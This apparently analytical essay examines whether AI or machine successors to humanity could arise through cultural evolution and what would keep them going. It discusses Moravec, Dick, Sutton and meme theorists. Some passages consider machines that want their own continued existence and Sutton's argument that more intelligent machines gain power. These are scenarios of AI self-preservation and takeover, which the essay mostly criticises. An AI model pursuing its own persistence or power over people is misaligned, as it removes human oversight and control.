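# Could machine successors arise through cultural transmission, and what would keep them going?

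## What a successor intelligence is, and why its origin and its persistence are separate questions

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, and he asked what sort of creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth". Butler thought that people were making it themselves. Machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* while animals and plants changed only slowly, and engineers kept adding the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would one day be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He saw this history as a kind of evolution, in which the watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped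 living things.

Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and similar predictions have accompanied his theory ever since. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the astronomer and historian Steven Dick gave the prediction a modern form, in which human culture produces the machines that come after humans. To judge such a claim, we need a stricter idea of a successor than Butler's.

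### Three tests of succession

A successor intelligence is a non-biological intelligence that inherits human knowledge, can continue without human upkeep, and takes over the leading role humans had. A mind that arrived from another star and took charge of the Earth would not count, because it would not have inherited human knowledge.

Butler wrote that people would have to deliver the machines' young, feed them, mend them when they were sick and turn their corpses into new machines. Until machines had reproductive organs of their own, they would depend on man "for even the continuance of their species", and if mankind died out they would fare at least as badly as humans would without animals. Butler's machines therefore fail the second test, even though they rule the world. Succession concerns what happens once the earlier holder of a position has gone, so the test is not too strict, even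 though humans depend on crops and livestock and nobody doubts that humans lead. A machine that would stop soon after people stopped tending it is a part of human civilisation, perhaps the most powerful part, and has not yet succeeded it.

An intelligence would take over the leading role from humans when the fate of other species, including humans, came to depend on its decisions. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and that the fate of many wild species depends on human decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the prospect of humans losing this role the "gorilla problem", because the future of gorillas depends on humans, their near relatives. Humans would not have to go extinct for the role to change hands. Butler expected people to live on as horses and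 dogs do, probably in more comfort than before.

Some cases only partly fit the definition. A large library, for example, holds more human knowledge than any person does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) counts libraries among the means by which knowledge builds up across generations, because people can search, annotate and edit what is in them. But if inheriting knowledge means that it shapes what the heir does, a library doesn't inherit the knowledge it stores, because it does nothing with it. The contents also last only if people keep copying them, since paper rots and disks fail.

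A computer virus does better on one point, since it can copy itself from machine to machine without anyone's permission. But people still build, power and connect those machines, so the virus depends on human upkeep even though humans don't control its copying. It also carries almost nothing of what humans know, and it doesn't lead anything.

An uploaded mind would be a working copy of a particular person's brain, running as a computer program. Nobody has made one. It would inherit all of that person's knowledge, and if uploads ran their own power stations and factories and held the leading role, they would pass all three tests. Some people would prefer to describe them as humanity continuing in another material. The tests can't be used to settle that, because it depends on what makes someone the same person over time. An upload would presumably also inherit the person's wish to stay alive,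 which would explain what keeps it going, but the persistence of a machine with a different origin would still need explaining.

The most realistic case is a powerful AI that a company maintains. It passes the first test because it learned from human writing, and it might go some way towards passing the third if it did most of the world's research and governments followed its advice. But it falls short on the second, because staff keep the data centres running and managers decide which versions to release and retire. Boudry and Friederich point out that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. The example is old by now, but the argument still applies when much more of the work is automated. An AI that wrote every line of code for its replacement would still need people to approve the replacement, pay for it and supply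 the electricity. The second test is a matter of degree, and a fair measure might be whether the system would keep working for minutes, months or indefinitely if every human stopped helping.

### How knowledge passes without genes

Cultural transmission is the passing on of information through learning, imitation, teaching or copying instead of genes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats culture as any socially learned information, from skills and beliefs to languages and institutional rules. Researchers commonly use a narrower definition. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as typical of the field, limit culture to information that individuals acquire "from other members of their species". Taken literally, that would mean that a machine that learned everything it knows from people had acquired no culture. The restriction made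 sense for studying animals, but learning itself does not seem to require it.

A human child receives genes once, at conception, from two people, but can go on learning for a lifetime from any number of teachers, related or not. Researchers call it vertical transmission when children learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from other members of the older generation, and horizontal when they learn from peers. According to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, minnows learn from one another to recognise a predator, so the knowledge can spread through a group of unrelated fish in much less than a generation. Although no one chooses their genetic parents, learners are selective about whom they copy, and people tend to copy those with prestige or whatever the majority does.

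Culture also passes on what people learn during their lives. A blacksmith who finds a better way to harden steel can't pass it on genetically, but can teach it to an apprentice the same afternoon, and the apprentice can improve on it the next year. Improvements therefore accumulate quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that powered flight went from the Wright brothers to the Moon landing in 66 years, while *Cosmos and Culture* (Dick and Lupisella, 2009) observes that humans 10,000 years ago were biologically much like humans today.

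These differences make a machine heir conceivable. Genetic inheritance needs a body that grows from the parents' cells, while cultural inheritance needs only a learner that can take in the information and act on it. But culture that spreads quickly can also be lost quickly, so an heir that receives a culture may not keep it. Traditions that young animals learn from their parents can be very stable, whereas those that spread among peers can vanish as fast as they came.

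### Lewontin's three conditions

Evolution by natural selection requires more than inheritance. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population must differ (variation), the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of heredity, and he named culture as one that would work. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use meet the conditions if one divides faster than the other.

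Selection can work even when heredity is imperfect. The Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches* gives a biological example from Peter and Rosemary Grant's long study of finches on Daphne Major, one of the Galápagos Islands. The birds' beaks varied in depth, and deep-beaked parents had deep-beaked young. In 1977 a drought left few seeds except large ones with thick husks, which only birds with large beaks could crack, and the population fell from about 1,400 to a few hundred. Beaks averaged 9.2 millimetres before the drought, 9.9 among the adults that survived it, and about 9.7 in the next generation. The young therefore inherited roughly 70 per cent of the survivors' advantage, or about 0.5 of the 0.7 millimetres.

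Boats are a cultural example. The French philosopher Alain remarked in 1908 that every boat is copied from another and that a very bad one sinks before anyone can copy it, so "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Rogers and Ehrlich, in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, looked for evidence of this kind of selection in canoes from ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. They recorded 96 functional features, such as how builders attached an outrigger, and 38 symbolic ones, such as carved figureheads and painted paddles. For each pair of island groups, they calculated the share of features that differed, excluding those that both groups lacked.

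The functional features differed less from island to island than the symbolic ones. If seaworthiness had played no part, both should have diverged at a similar pace. When Rogers and Ehrlich shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" at random among the features, they got a result at least as extreme only 56 times in 10,000. They infer that inferior designs tended to disappear through lost crews, poor catches and failed migrations, but concede that builders who took care to keep what worked would have produced the same pattern. The study is good evidence that features tested at sea change more slowly, but weaker evidence about whether losses at sea or builders' choices were responsible. The same doubt arises with machines, since people deliberately choose which ones to copy.

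Lewontin came to think that culture fits the scheme badly, and in 1999 he and Joseph Fracchia denied that cultural change has any counterpart to biological reproduction and selection. From the three conditions we can work out what would follow if machines varied, reproduced at different rates and resembled their predecessors, but not whether they do.

### Wanting to continue and being of a kind that continues

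None of the three conditions mentions a purpose, which can be either a final goal or an instrumental one. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals only because they help with something else. Someone saving up for a boat wants the money instrumentally, and no longer has a reason to save for it if they are given the boat.

Survival can be an unconditional goal or a means to another goal. A mountaineer may want to get down alive to bring up a child, and may also simply want to live, a wish that will remain after the child has grown up. The distinction could determine how long a machine lasts. A system that keeps running only to complete a calculation has no reason to continue once the calculation is complete. Boudry and Friederich call AI agents "selfish" in the ordinary sense only if their unconditional goals include their own continued existence, whatever their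 designers want.

A virus has neither sort of goal. The influenza virus is genetic material in an envelope of protein and fat, with no nervous system or concept of the future. It persists because some particles entered cells, and those cells made more particles like them. Each particle soon perishes, but the lineage continues as a chain of parents and offspring in which each generation resembles the one before.

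Selection can act even on molecules, which have no goals. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put an RNA molecule in a test tube with an enzyme that copies RNA and the building blocks to make more. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the faulty copies multiplied faster than the original. The original type and one mutant both doubled every minute under normal conditions. When a chemical that hinders copying was present, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant, which was resistant, took 2.0. If those rates held for an hour, equal starting amounts would become about 40,000 mutant molecules for each one of the original type.

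When biologists call genes "selfish", they mean that genes are replicators, things whose own features affect how often they are copied. Boudry and Friederich find the metaphor helpful where no intelligent agent is doing the selecting. It explains little about cocker spaniels, because breeders' taste accounts for the floppy ears well enough without the idea that the dogs' genes tricked the breeders.

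An individual can want to persist without belonging to a kind that persists, and the reverse is also possible. Some social insects die attacking intruders to protect their hive, so selection has favoured individuals that do not save themselves. A person may long to live for ever and leave no descendants. The two go together in most animals, because those that avoid danger tend to leave more young, but one cannot safely be inferred from the other in machines. A program with no goals could spread to every computer on Earth because people found it useful, and a single AI with no offspring could want very much to continue.

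Butler did not consider what would keep his machines going without people. He gave them human attendants to feed and repair them, and described them as free of ambition and regret, with "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". If the attendants had died, nothing in this character would have led the machines to look for fuel or build replacements. He could have been right about how the machines would arise, yet they might still have stopped within a generation. So we need to ask both whether an intelligence that inherits human culture could arise and become able to do without people, and what would keep it going if it did.

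## Moravec's and Dick's argument that culture will produce machine successors

Hans Moravec thought that the handover from humans to machines had already begun. He called it a "genetic takeover" in *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1987), a paper for a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, and explained the idea to general readers a year later in his book *Mind Children*. Steven Dick later extended the argument from the Earth to the whole universe.

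### Moravec's takeover

According to Moravec, the distant ancestors of humans inherited nearly all their information through their genes, while people now also rely on a large and fast-growing body of cultural information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Printing and later inventions have sped up its flow. This culture still depends completely on human beings, but machines do more of its upkeep every year. Moravec predicts that machines will sooner or later know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", because culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

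The conclusion depends on machines being able to repair themselves, build replacements and improve. Machines that could repair themselves but not build replacements would eventually wear out, and machines that could do both but never improve might not survive a change in their surroundings. Moravec's condition is therefore slightly stricter than the test that Butler's machines failed, which was to continue without human upkeep.

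Machines could do a growing share of the upkeep without ever doing all of it. If they took over half of the remaining human work every decade, people would still be doing about 3 per cent of the original work after fifty years. If that 3 per cent included repairing power stations, the machines would be almost as dependent as before. Moravec expects that "virtually no essential human function" will lack an artificial counterpart, but a single missing function could stop all the others. Even if a machine existed for every function, there might be no group of machines that could perform them all together.

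In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, with roughly the brainpower of reptiles from 2000, mammals from 2010, primates from 2020 and humans from 2030. He expected the first generation to work in factories and eventually clean houses, but no general-purpose robot was doing so by 2010. The delay is only weak evidence against a prediction that something will happen "sooner or later", but because that prediction has no deadline, it is hard to see what would be strong evidence against it.

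Moravec took the idea of a takeover from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed in 1966 that life began with clay crystals. A clay crystal grows from a solution, and irregularities in its structure can repeat as new layers form. If the crystal breaks, each piece can keep growing with the same irregularities. Patterns that made clay grow faster, or stay in place when water flowed over it, would have become more common. According to the theory, some organic molecules stuck to the crystals and helped them grow, and the clay's chemistry eventually produced RNA. For a time, organisms would have contained two hereditary materials, which the website *The Origin of Life* treats as typical of a genetic takeover. RNA stored information far more efficiently, so it displaced the clay.

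Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith* collects other scientists' responses to the clay theory. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected it because nobody had convincingly shown that clay has heredity, and because even evolving clay might never have become complex enough to produce RNA. The physicist Paul Davies also found very little experimental support for the theory but considered the principle of takeover sound.

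Davies is right that the principle can hold without the clay example, but Moravec then loses his case of a takeover that left nothing of the old system behind. The change from RNA to DNA is a better-supported precedent. Waring and Wood call it the most closely studied transition of this kind in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*. DNA probably became the permanent store because it is more stable, but every living cell still uses RNA to read its DNA. By analogy, machines could become the main store of human culture and still need people to use it.

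Moravec's takeover also differs from both of these in what the successor inherits. In the clay theory, no pattern in the crystals had to reappear in the RNA. Moravec's machines would pass the test of inheriting human knowledge, which a new hereditary material need not do.

### Dick's postbiological universe

If machines replace their makers on Earth within a few centuries, the same may have happened elsewhere long ago. *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003) concludes that most intelligence in the universe may now be artificial, a possibility Dick calls a "postbiological universe". He claims only that intelligence probably becomes artificial where it arises and lasts, not that it is common.

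Dick's first premise is that civilisations could be very old. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, and he estimates that the first Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the first civilisations could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. Considering other astronomers' estimates as well, he puts the maximum age of civilisations at between 1.7 and 8 billion years.

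The second premise is that a technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years and probably much longer. Dick calls this lifetime L, after the last term in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy. The third premise is that cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

Dick uses these to derive three ranges for L, counted from the start of the computer age. A civilisation that lasts less than 100 years remains biological. One that lasts between 100 and 1,000 years may reach a mixed stage of cyborgs and genetically engineered people, and one that lasts more than 1,000 years almost certainly becomes postbiological.

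He then estimates that only one civilisation in a million is biological. To get this figure, he divides the length of the biological phase, about a thousand years, by a total lifetime of about a billion:

1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

If civilisations arise at a steady rate and are biological only for their first thousand years, the fraction that are biological at a random moment depends on how long they last. If they all last a billion years, one in a million will be biological. The fraction rises to one in a thousand if they last a million years, and to one in ten if they last 10,000 years.

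Lifetimes could also differ greatly from one civilisation to another. Suppose that out of every million civilisations, one builds lasting machines and survives for a billion years, while all the others die after a thousand. The short-lived ones add up to about a billion years, the same as the single survivor, so about half the civilisations in existence at any moment would be machines. Dick could therefore be right about the universe even if succession almost never happened. Machine civilisations would be common because they last, but a young civilisation like ours would have only one chance in a million of producing one, so we can't use his estimate to work out what will happen on Earth.

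### A trend among societies or a motive in each machine

Dick links cultural evolution to artificial intelligence through what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that the chief force behind cultural evolution is the preservation, growth and passing on of knowledge and intelligence, and that societies will increase intelligence wherever they can. His main reason is that knowledge gives individuals and societies a competitive advantage. He argues that greater intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other hominids, and that a society that passed up the chance to become more intelligent would put itself at risk.

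This claim is about a trend among whole societies, but later in the same paper Dick uses it to describe what individual machines would want. He writes that "the improvement of knowledge and intelligence" would drive postbiologicals, and that they would constantly try to learn about emerging cultures even if they did not want to talk to them.

Intelligence can increase across societies without anyone valuing it for its own sake. Suppose that 50 of 100 societies invest in ever more intelligent machines because they fear their neighbours, and the other 50 do not. If 10 of the investors and 40 of the others collapse, the share of investors rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Intelligence has then gone up across the surviving societies, but the investors only want to be safe, and they might stop paying for research if the danger passed. Similarly, the finches' beaks on Daphne Major became deeper without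 any bird wanting a deeper beak. Valuing knowledge does not guarantee that it grows, either, since a society full of curious people can still lose knowledge if nobody writes it down.

The two readings differ on what would keep a successor going. If the trend depends on rivalry, it gives a single machine intelligence with no rivals no reason to keep learning or even keep running. If every machine has the motive, something must have put it there, and Dick does not explain what. One could define an agent that seeks only knowledge, but a trend among societies would not be enough to create one.

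Moravec leaves a similar gap in *Mind Children*, where he describes how "a mind that aspires to immortality" would constantly have to adapt but does not show that machines would have this aspiration. Six years later, he imagined robot companies of superhuman intelligence that would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". He thought people could build robots to enjoy serving them, and cited the worker castes of social insects as a natural precedent. On his account, then, machines could be able to maintain themselves for ever and still shut down when the law required it.

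### Testing Dick's premises

The premise about age is fairly secure, but it concerns only how old a civilisation could be. Our own civilisation is the only case we have for estimating the lifetime L, and Dick acknowledges that it shows only that L is at least about 100 years. He is optimistic because human civilisation as a whole has survived five thousand years of ups and downs, and he thinks some part of it would survive even a nuclear war. But he also cites estimates that a comet or asteroid large enough to bring down civilisation may strike about every 300,000 years, and he quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who gave civilisation a 70 per cent chance of lasting another five centuries. Our survival so far is weak evidence about the typical lifetime, because only members of a surviving civilisation can observe that it has survived.

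The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which comes close to assuming the conclusion because it already includes the claim that culture will produce something beyond biological intelligence. Dick admits that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution exists, and that even a good one might not predict a culture's future, just as biologists can't predict the course of evolution from natural selection. He therefore extrapolates from present trends. For the timing, he relies on forecasts by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, so his bands are not independent support for Moravec.

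Dick (2008), in *Don't expect ET to be like us*, states some of his assumptions, including long-term progress in culture and the possibility of "strong AI", meaning machines functionally equivalent to human intelligence. He concedes that he has not made the argument "with deductive rigour" but thinks the possibility deserves serious study.

People might also decide not to build successors. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that governments should regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick answers that such objections leave out cultural evolution and may weaken as the Intelligence Principle takes effect. But laws and taboos are part of culture too, and cultural evolution could make them stronger. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity’s cosmic future*, applies Dick's principle to alien civilisations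 but allows that one might reject the postbiological stage for religious or philosophical reasons.

A better reply for Dick is that a ban would have a long time in which to fail. It must hold everywhere for as long as anyone could build a successor, and one failure might be enough to end it. If a ban had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. That rate is only an illustration, and if enforcement kept improving, the yearly risk could fall fast enough for a ban to last indefinitely.

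Even if machines succeeded their makers, they might not be the final stage. Dick accepted this in 2003, when he wrote that postbiologicals would continue to evolve culturally, but in 2008 he listed the opposite among the assumptions of his scenario. The astronomer Milan Ćirković examines the question at more length in *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018). He argues that in many scenarios postbiological civilisations would gradually merge back into the natural universe, until the products of their culture were indistinguishable from their environment. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, suggests that an intellect with flawless memory and unlimited capacity to process information would not need technological civilisation at all. Both ideas are very speculative, and Ćirković admits this about his own.

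In an earlier paper, *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that common accounts of what postbiological successors would want are contradictory. Enthusiasts expect successors to leave biology behind, yet also expect them to have an urge to expand, which seems inherited from biology. He thinks advanced civilisations would more probably stay compact and optimise what they already have. If he is right, we can't assume that a successor would share even the most familiar drives of living things.

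### Culture overtaking genes in humans

Dick had no accepted theory of how culture overtakes biology, but the social scientist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood have since proposed one for humans in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021). They returned to it in the journal *BioScience* in 2025, arguing that culture is overtaking genetics as the main force in human evolution, according to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*.

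To compare the two kinds of inheritance, Waring and Wood use the breeder's equation, which gives the speed at which selection changes a trait:

ΔZ = h²S / G

S is how far selection shifts the trait among the parents, and h², the heritability, is the fraction of that shift that the next generation inherits. G is the length of a generation. In the finch example, S was the survivors' advantage in beak depth, and h² was 0.7 because their young inherited 70 per cent of that advantage.

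Each of these terms can allow culture to change faster than genes. Teachers correct their pupils' mistakes, which can raise heritability, and learners can raise S by copying only the best performers. The largest difference is in G, because people can pass on a skill seconds after learning it, while a human genetic generation takes decades. Other things being equal, a skill passed on once a year would change 20 times as fast as a genetic trait with a 20-year generation.

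Waring and Wood describe a transition in three stages. At first, genes that help people learn from one another spread. Genes and culture then evolve together, as when dairy farming favoured adults who could digest milk. In the last stage, culture solves problems before genes can respond. Caesarean sections, for example, save mothers and babies who might have died, and so weaken selection against the traits that make birth difficult. They estimate that humans entered this stage recently, but call the transition "far from complete" because genes still have a very large influence on human traits.

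Moravec argues that culture replaces genes as the main form of inheritance, and that machines replace humans as the carriers of culture. Waring and Wood provide evidence only for the first change. The end state they describe is a highly integrated society, still made up of people, in which institutions such as hospitals control reproduction and groups matter more than individuals.

Even the first change is disputed. The blog post *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* reports on a mathematical analysis whose authors doubt that culture can break free of genetic evolution. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* credits El Mouden and colleagues with showing when culture and genetic evolution tend to push in the same direction, but objects that they neglect culture's influence on genes.

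Genes might hold culture back, because if a culture led its members to have fewer children, genes that made people resist it would spread. This objection applies only while the carriers of culture have genes. Machines would have none, so the objection is more damaging to the idea of a cultural takeover within humanity than to Moravec's last step.

### Sutton's case that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion using almost no evolutionary theory. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He reasons that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and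 power. In *The future of AI*, he also calls AI the "inevitable next big step" in the development of the universe.

He is right that no government or organisation speaks for humanity, but people can sometimes hold back from using a technology without such a body. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has yet produced a verified human clone. Restraint would be harder with more intelligent machines, because states have a great deal to gain from them and little to gain from cloning people.

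Researchers will probably understand intelligence if they have enough time, but succession may not depend on it, because engineers already train systems they don't fully understand. Sutton expects researchers to go beyond human intelligence. His expectation, like Dick's Intelligence Principle, holds only if builders keep competing and neither a ban nor a technical limit stops them.

Sutton's claim that intelligence leads to power needs the most support. Among humans, the most intelligent people are rarely the most powerful. Sutton could answer that the gap between humans and other apes is a better comparison, and Dick's point about extinct hominids would help him. But Moravec described how humans might stay in charge of more intelligent robots around 2050. Robots would run industry but have no vote. Human voters would tax the robot companies to pay everyone a pension, and would write the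 law into the companies' software. This arrangement could fail, and Moravec allowed for rogue machines with unpleasant goals. Still, intelligence leads to power only if machines seek power or some process favours the ones that do. Sutton defends neither condition when he lays out his four steps.

"Inevitable" is also too strong. If each of the four claims were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all were true would be about 66 per cent. And Sutton's conclusion covers augmented humans, who would not be a non-biological intelligence.

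Patel accepted all four of Sutton's claims and disagreed mainly about how people should respond. He compared AI to children, whose parents can give them good values without planning their careers. If the comparison holds, a successor's motives will depend partly on what people teach it, a factor missing from Sutton's claims.

Sutton differs from Moravec about how one generation of machines would lead to the next. He calls humans, animals and plants replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. In the age of design that he expects, AIs will design other AIs, and copying may disappear. Lewontin's condition of heredity might then fail, because a machine that another machine designed from scratch need not resemble its designer. The psychologist Susan Blackmore argues nearly the opposite, that machines are themselves becoming copiers of culture. Machines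 could pass on knowledge in either case, and Dick expected each one to give its successor everything it had learned.

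## What counts as cultural reproduction

Sutton and Blackmore disagree about whether machines will go on copying anything, so it matters what counts as a copy. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he thought genes might not be the only things that evolve through copying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". That includes even a stretch of DNA that has no effect on whether it gets copied. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a handbook, describes how he also distinguished passive replicators from active ones, which influence how often they are copied. Only active replicators can explain why some things spread more than others.

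Dawkins listed three basic properties of replicators: longevity, fecundity (the number of copies) and copy-fidelity (their accuracy). Longevity refers to the information, since no single molecule of DNA lasts very long. He also separated replicators from their "vehicles", such as animal bodies, which interact with the world in ways that help the replicators multiply. A dog is a vehicle because each puppy inherits a reshuffled half of its genes rather than a copy of the whole dog.

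Dawkins coined the word "meme" for anything in culture that people copy by imitation, such as a song, a skill or a story. If memes are replicators, culture has been evolving by selection for as long as people have imitated one another.

### Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore counts genes as the first replicator and memes as the second, and argues that digital information is becoming the third. In a 2008 lecture, she called it "temes", short for technological memes. She switched to "tremes" in 2014 because people kept misspelling "temes", as she explains in *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*.

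She argues that the vehicle of one replicator can become the copying machinery of the next. Genes built the bodies of apes, and one kind of ape began to imitate, which started the evolution of memes. Memes then led people to build computers, and computers have begun to copy information of their own.

A new replicator takes more than a new kind of information. In *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines*, Blackmore (2009) also requires machines to carry out all three steps of copying, varying and selecting. A printing press fails because it only copies, and mobile phones fail for the same reason. For books, writers produce the variation by combining words in new ways, and readers and publishers do the selecting. Blackmore thought search engines were starting to take over selection as well.

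Blackmore has changed her view several times on how far machines meet this test. In 2008 she thought that machines able to do all three steps were about to appear. Two years later, in *Temes*, she guessed that the amount of information that passed was "tiny but growing", and asked whether any expert could measure it. By *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness* (Blackmore, 2014), she did not know whether any information passed at all. She added that people would by definition be unaware of it, except through the energy and computing power it used. Yet *The Next Replicator* (Blackmore, 2015) describes thinking machines already following their own evolutionary paths. Nguyen-Robertson's *Memes and Tremes*, an account of a 2018 lecture, reports that machines now do all three steps independently.

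The examples from that lecture don't settle the matter. One was the software that Amazon and Google use to choose advertisements, but its choices are based on users' past behaviour. Another was a pair of Facebook chatbots that developed their own language before someone switched them off. For that language to evolve, other programs would have had to adopt different versions of it, and some versions would have had to spread more than others.

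Automatically generated spam websites, which Blackmore mentioned in 2010, are a better candidate. One program could assemble pages from scraps of other pages, a search engine could rank them, and further programs could copy whatever ranks highly, all without anyone reading the pages. But the search engine's ranking is still an attempt to predict what people want to read.

In *Memes and the Singularity* (Novella, 2009), the neurologist Steven Novella largely agrees with Blackmore but thinks the cycle is incomplete without humans, who give the information its context and use. He also doubts that anyone could say exactly when machines had crossed the line, especially if people merged their brains with AI.

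Blackmore could reply that a replicator doesn't stop being one because humans have a use for it. Wheat has genes even though farmers choose which seed to sow. But her test also requires machines to do the selecting. If human wants decide what spreads, people are still doing the selecting, even if software carries out their choices. One way to draw Novella's line is to ask whether the same variants would keep spreading if people stopped looking at the results.

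Passing Blackmore's test would not amount to succession. She accepts that temes need people to build their machines and run the power stations. People would become dispensable only later, once the machines could also reproduce themselves. She suggests this might happen through nanotechnology, or through servers that had their own power supplies and could repair themselves.

### Copying an idea or rebuilding it

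The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that culture consists of replicators. He sets three conditions for replication. The original must cause the copy, the copy must resemble it in the relevant ways, and the information that makes them alike must come from the original.

Much of culture fails the third condition. Suppose someone whistles the first few notes of "Happy Birthday" and a child sings the whole song. The whistling caused the singing and the tunes match, but the child already knew the song. Sperber (2000) concludes in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* that a causal chain can link very similar items even when no memes are inherited.

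*The Trouble with Memes* supports him, arguing that accurate transmission is the exception in culture because people constantly change information as they communicate. If each person who retold a story kept 90 per cent of its details, only about 35 per cent would be left after ten retellings. Yet some folk tales have lasted through many more retellings. Sperber argues that this stability needs explaining and does not itself prove that people copy accurately. Listeners may restore lost details because they already expect the wolf to be wicked and the youngest child to win.

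One reply is that evolution doesn't need anything as exact as a gene. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White argues this in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, criticising both supporters and opponents of memes for taking the comparison with genes too literally. Another reply is that people do copy some things. In *Replicate after reading*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts much of Sperber's case but still finds cultural replication a valid and useful idea. He distinguishes between extracting information from a source and having the source evoke what one already knows. Someone learning a stranger's telephone number must extract it, because they can't work it out from what they already know.

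Sperber's objection doesn't apply when computers copy files, because every bit comes from the original and software can check for errors. But it does apply when one model learns from another. If two language models tell the story of Cinderella, they probably both learned it from human books, rather than one inheriting it from the other.

The philosopher of biology John Wilkins, once an enthusiast for memes, accepts in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009) that culture evolves but finds hardly any replicators in it. He argues that ideas and practices usually have no code and no fixed place where alternatives compete, as versions of a gene do. He questions Dawkins's example of a meme, the fashion for wearing a baseball cap backwards, by asking how many degrees the cap must be turned to count as backwards.

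Wilkins also recalls watching someone extract pure DNA, which slowly broke down in its test tube. DNA replicates only inside a cell, with the help of much other machinery. He therefore prefers to speak of "reproducers", a concept he takes from the philosopher James Griesemer. A reproducer is a material thing that comes from a parent and resembles that parent more than it resembles others. Griesemer requires some matter to pass from parent to offspring, as it does when a cell divides, while Wilkins requires only a causal connection, such as a template. Wilkins thinks machines that reproduced would evolve, but since every new species does too, he sees no reason to treat them as a third great stage in history.

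Wilkins's complaint about codes does not fit modern AI very well. A trained model stores what it has learned as weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these are digital. His denial that even computers had given cultural evolution a viable candidate for digital information now seems too strong. But a stored file of weights, like DNA in a test tube, does nothing by itself. It needs chips, software and electricity.

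### Populations that are more or less Darwinian

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that populations can be more or less Darwinian, which avoids having to sort everything into replicators and non-replicators. Any population that meets Lewontin's three conditions is Darwinian in a minimal sense, but selection can build complex adaptations over many generations only in the clearest cases. Marginal cases only roughly meet the conditions.

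Two of his dimensions are the fidelity of heredity and the amount of variation. A third is competition, meaning how much one individual's reproduction reduces another's. Competition is low for Lewontin's bacteria, which have plenty of broth, and high for AI models that need the same scarce chips.

The fourth, continuity, measures whether small changes in an individual make only small differences to its success. Changing one character in a computer program can stop it from working, while a tiny change to one weight in a large model usually makes no noticeable difference. Selection can improve things gradually only if continuity is fairly high.

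Finally, Godfrey-Smith asks how far success depends on an individual's intrinsic features. If a model spreads because it writes better code, selection favours whatever makes its code better. But if it spreads because its owner has more money for advertising, the population changes and the models may not improve.

Reproduction also comes in degrees. He considers whether a new individual starts from a bottleneck, as a person grows from a single cell, whether some parts specialise in reproduction, and how well the parts work together as a whole. A company that opens a branch by sending half its staff there has no bottleneck and no specialised reproductive part, so it is doubtful that the company has reproduced.

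Godfrey-Smith also recognises "scaffolded" reproducers, which rely on outside machinery to reproduce. Viruses are the usual example, and AI models would also count. Relying on outside machinery therefore doesn't rule out evolution, but scaffolded reproducers will stop reproducing when that machinery stops.

### Rainey's three routes

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether people and AI could together become a new kind of individual. New kinds of individual have arisen before, when genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged to form complex cells, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. In each case, parts that had reproduced independently came to reproduce as a whole.

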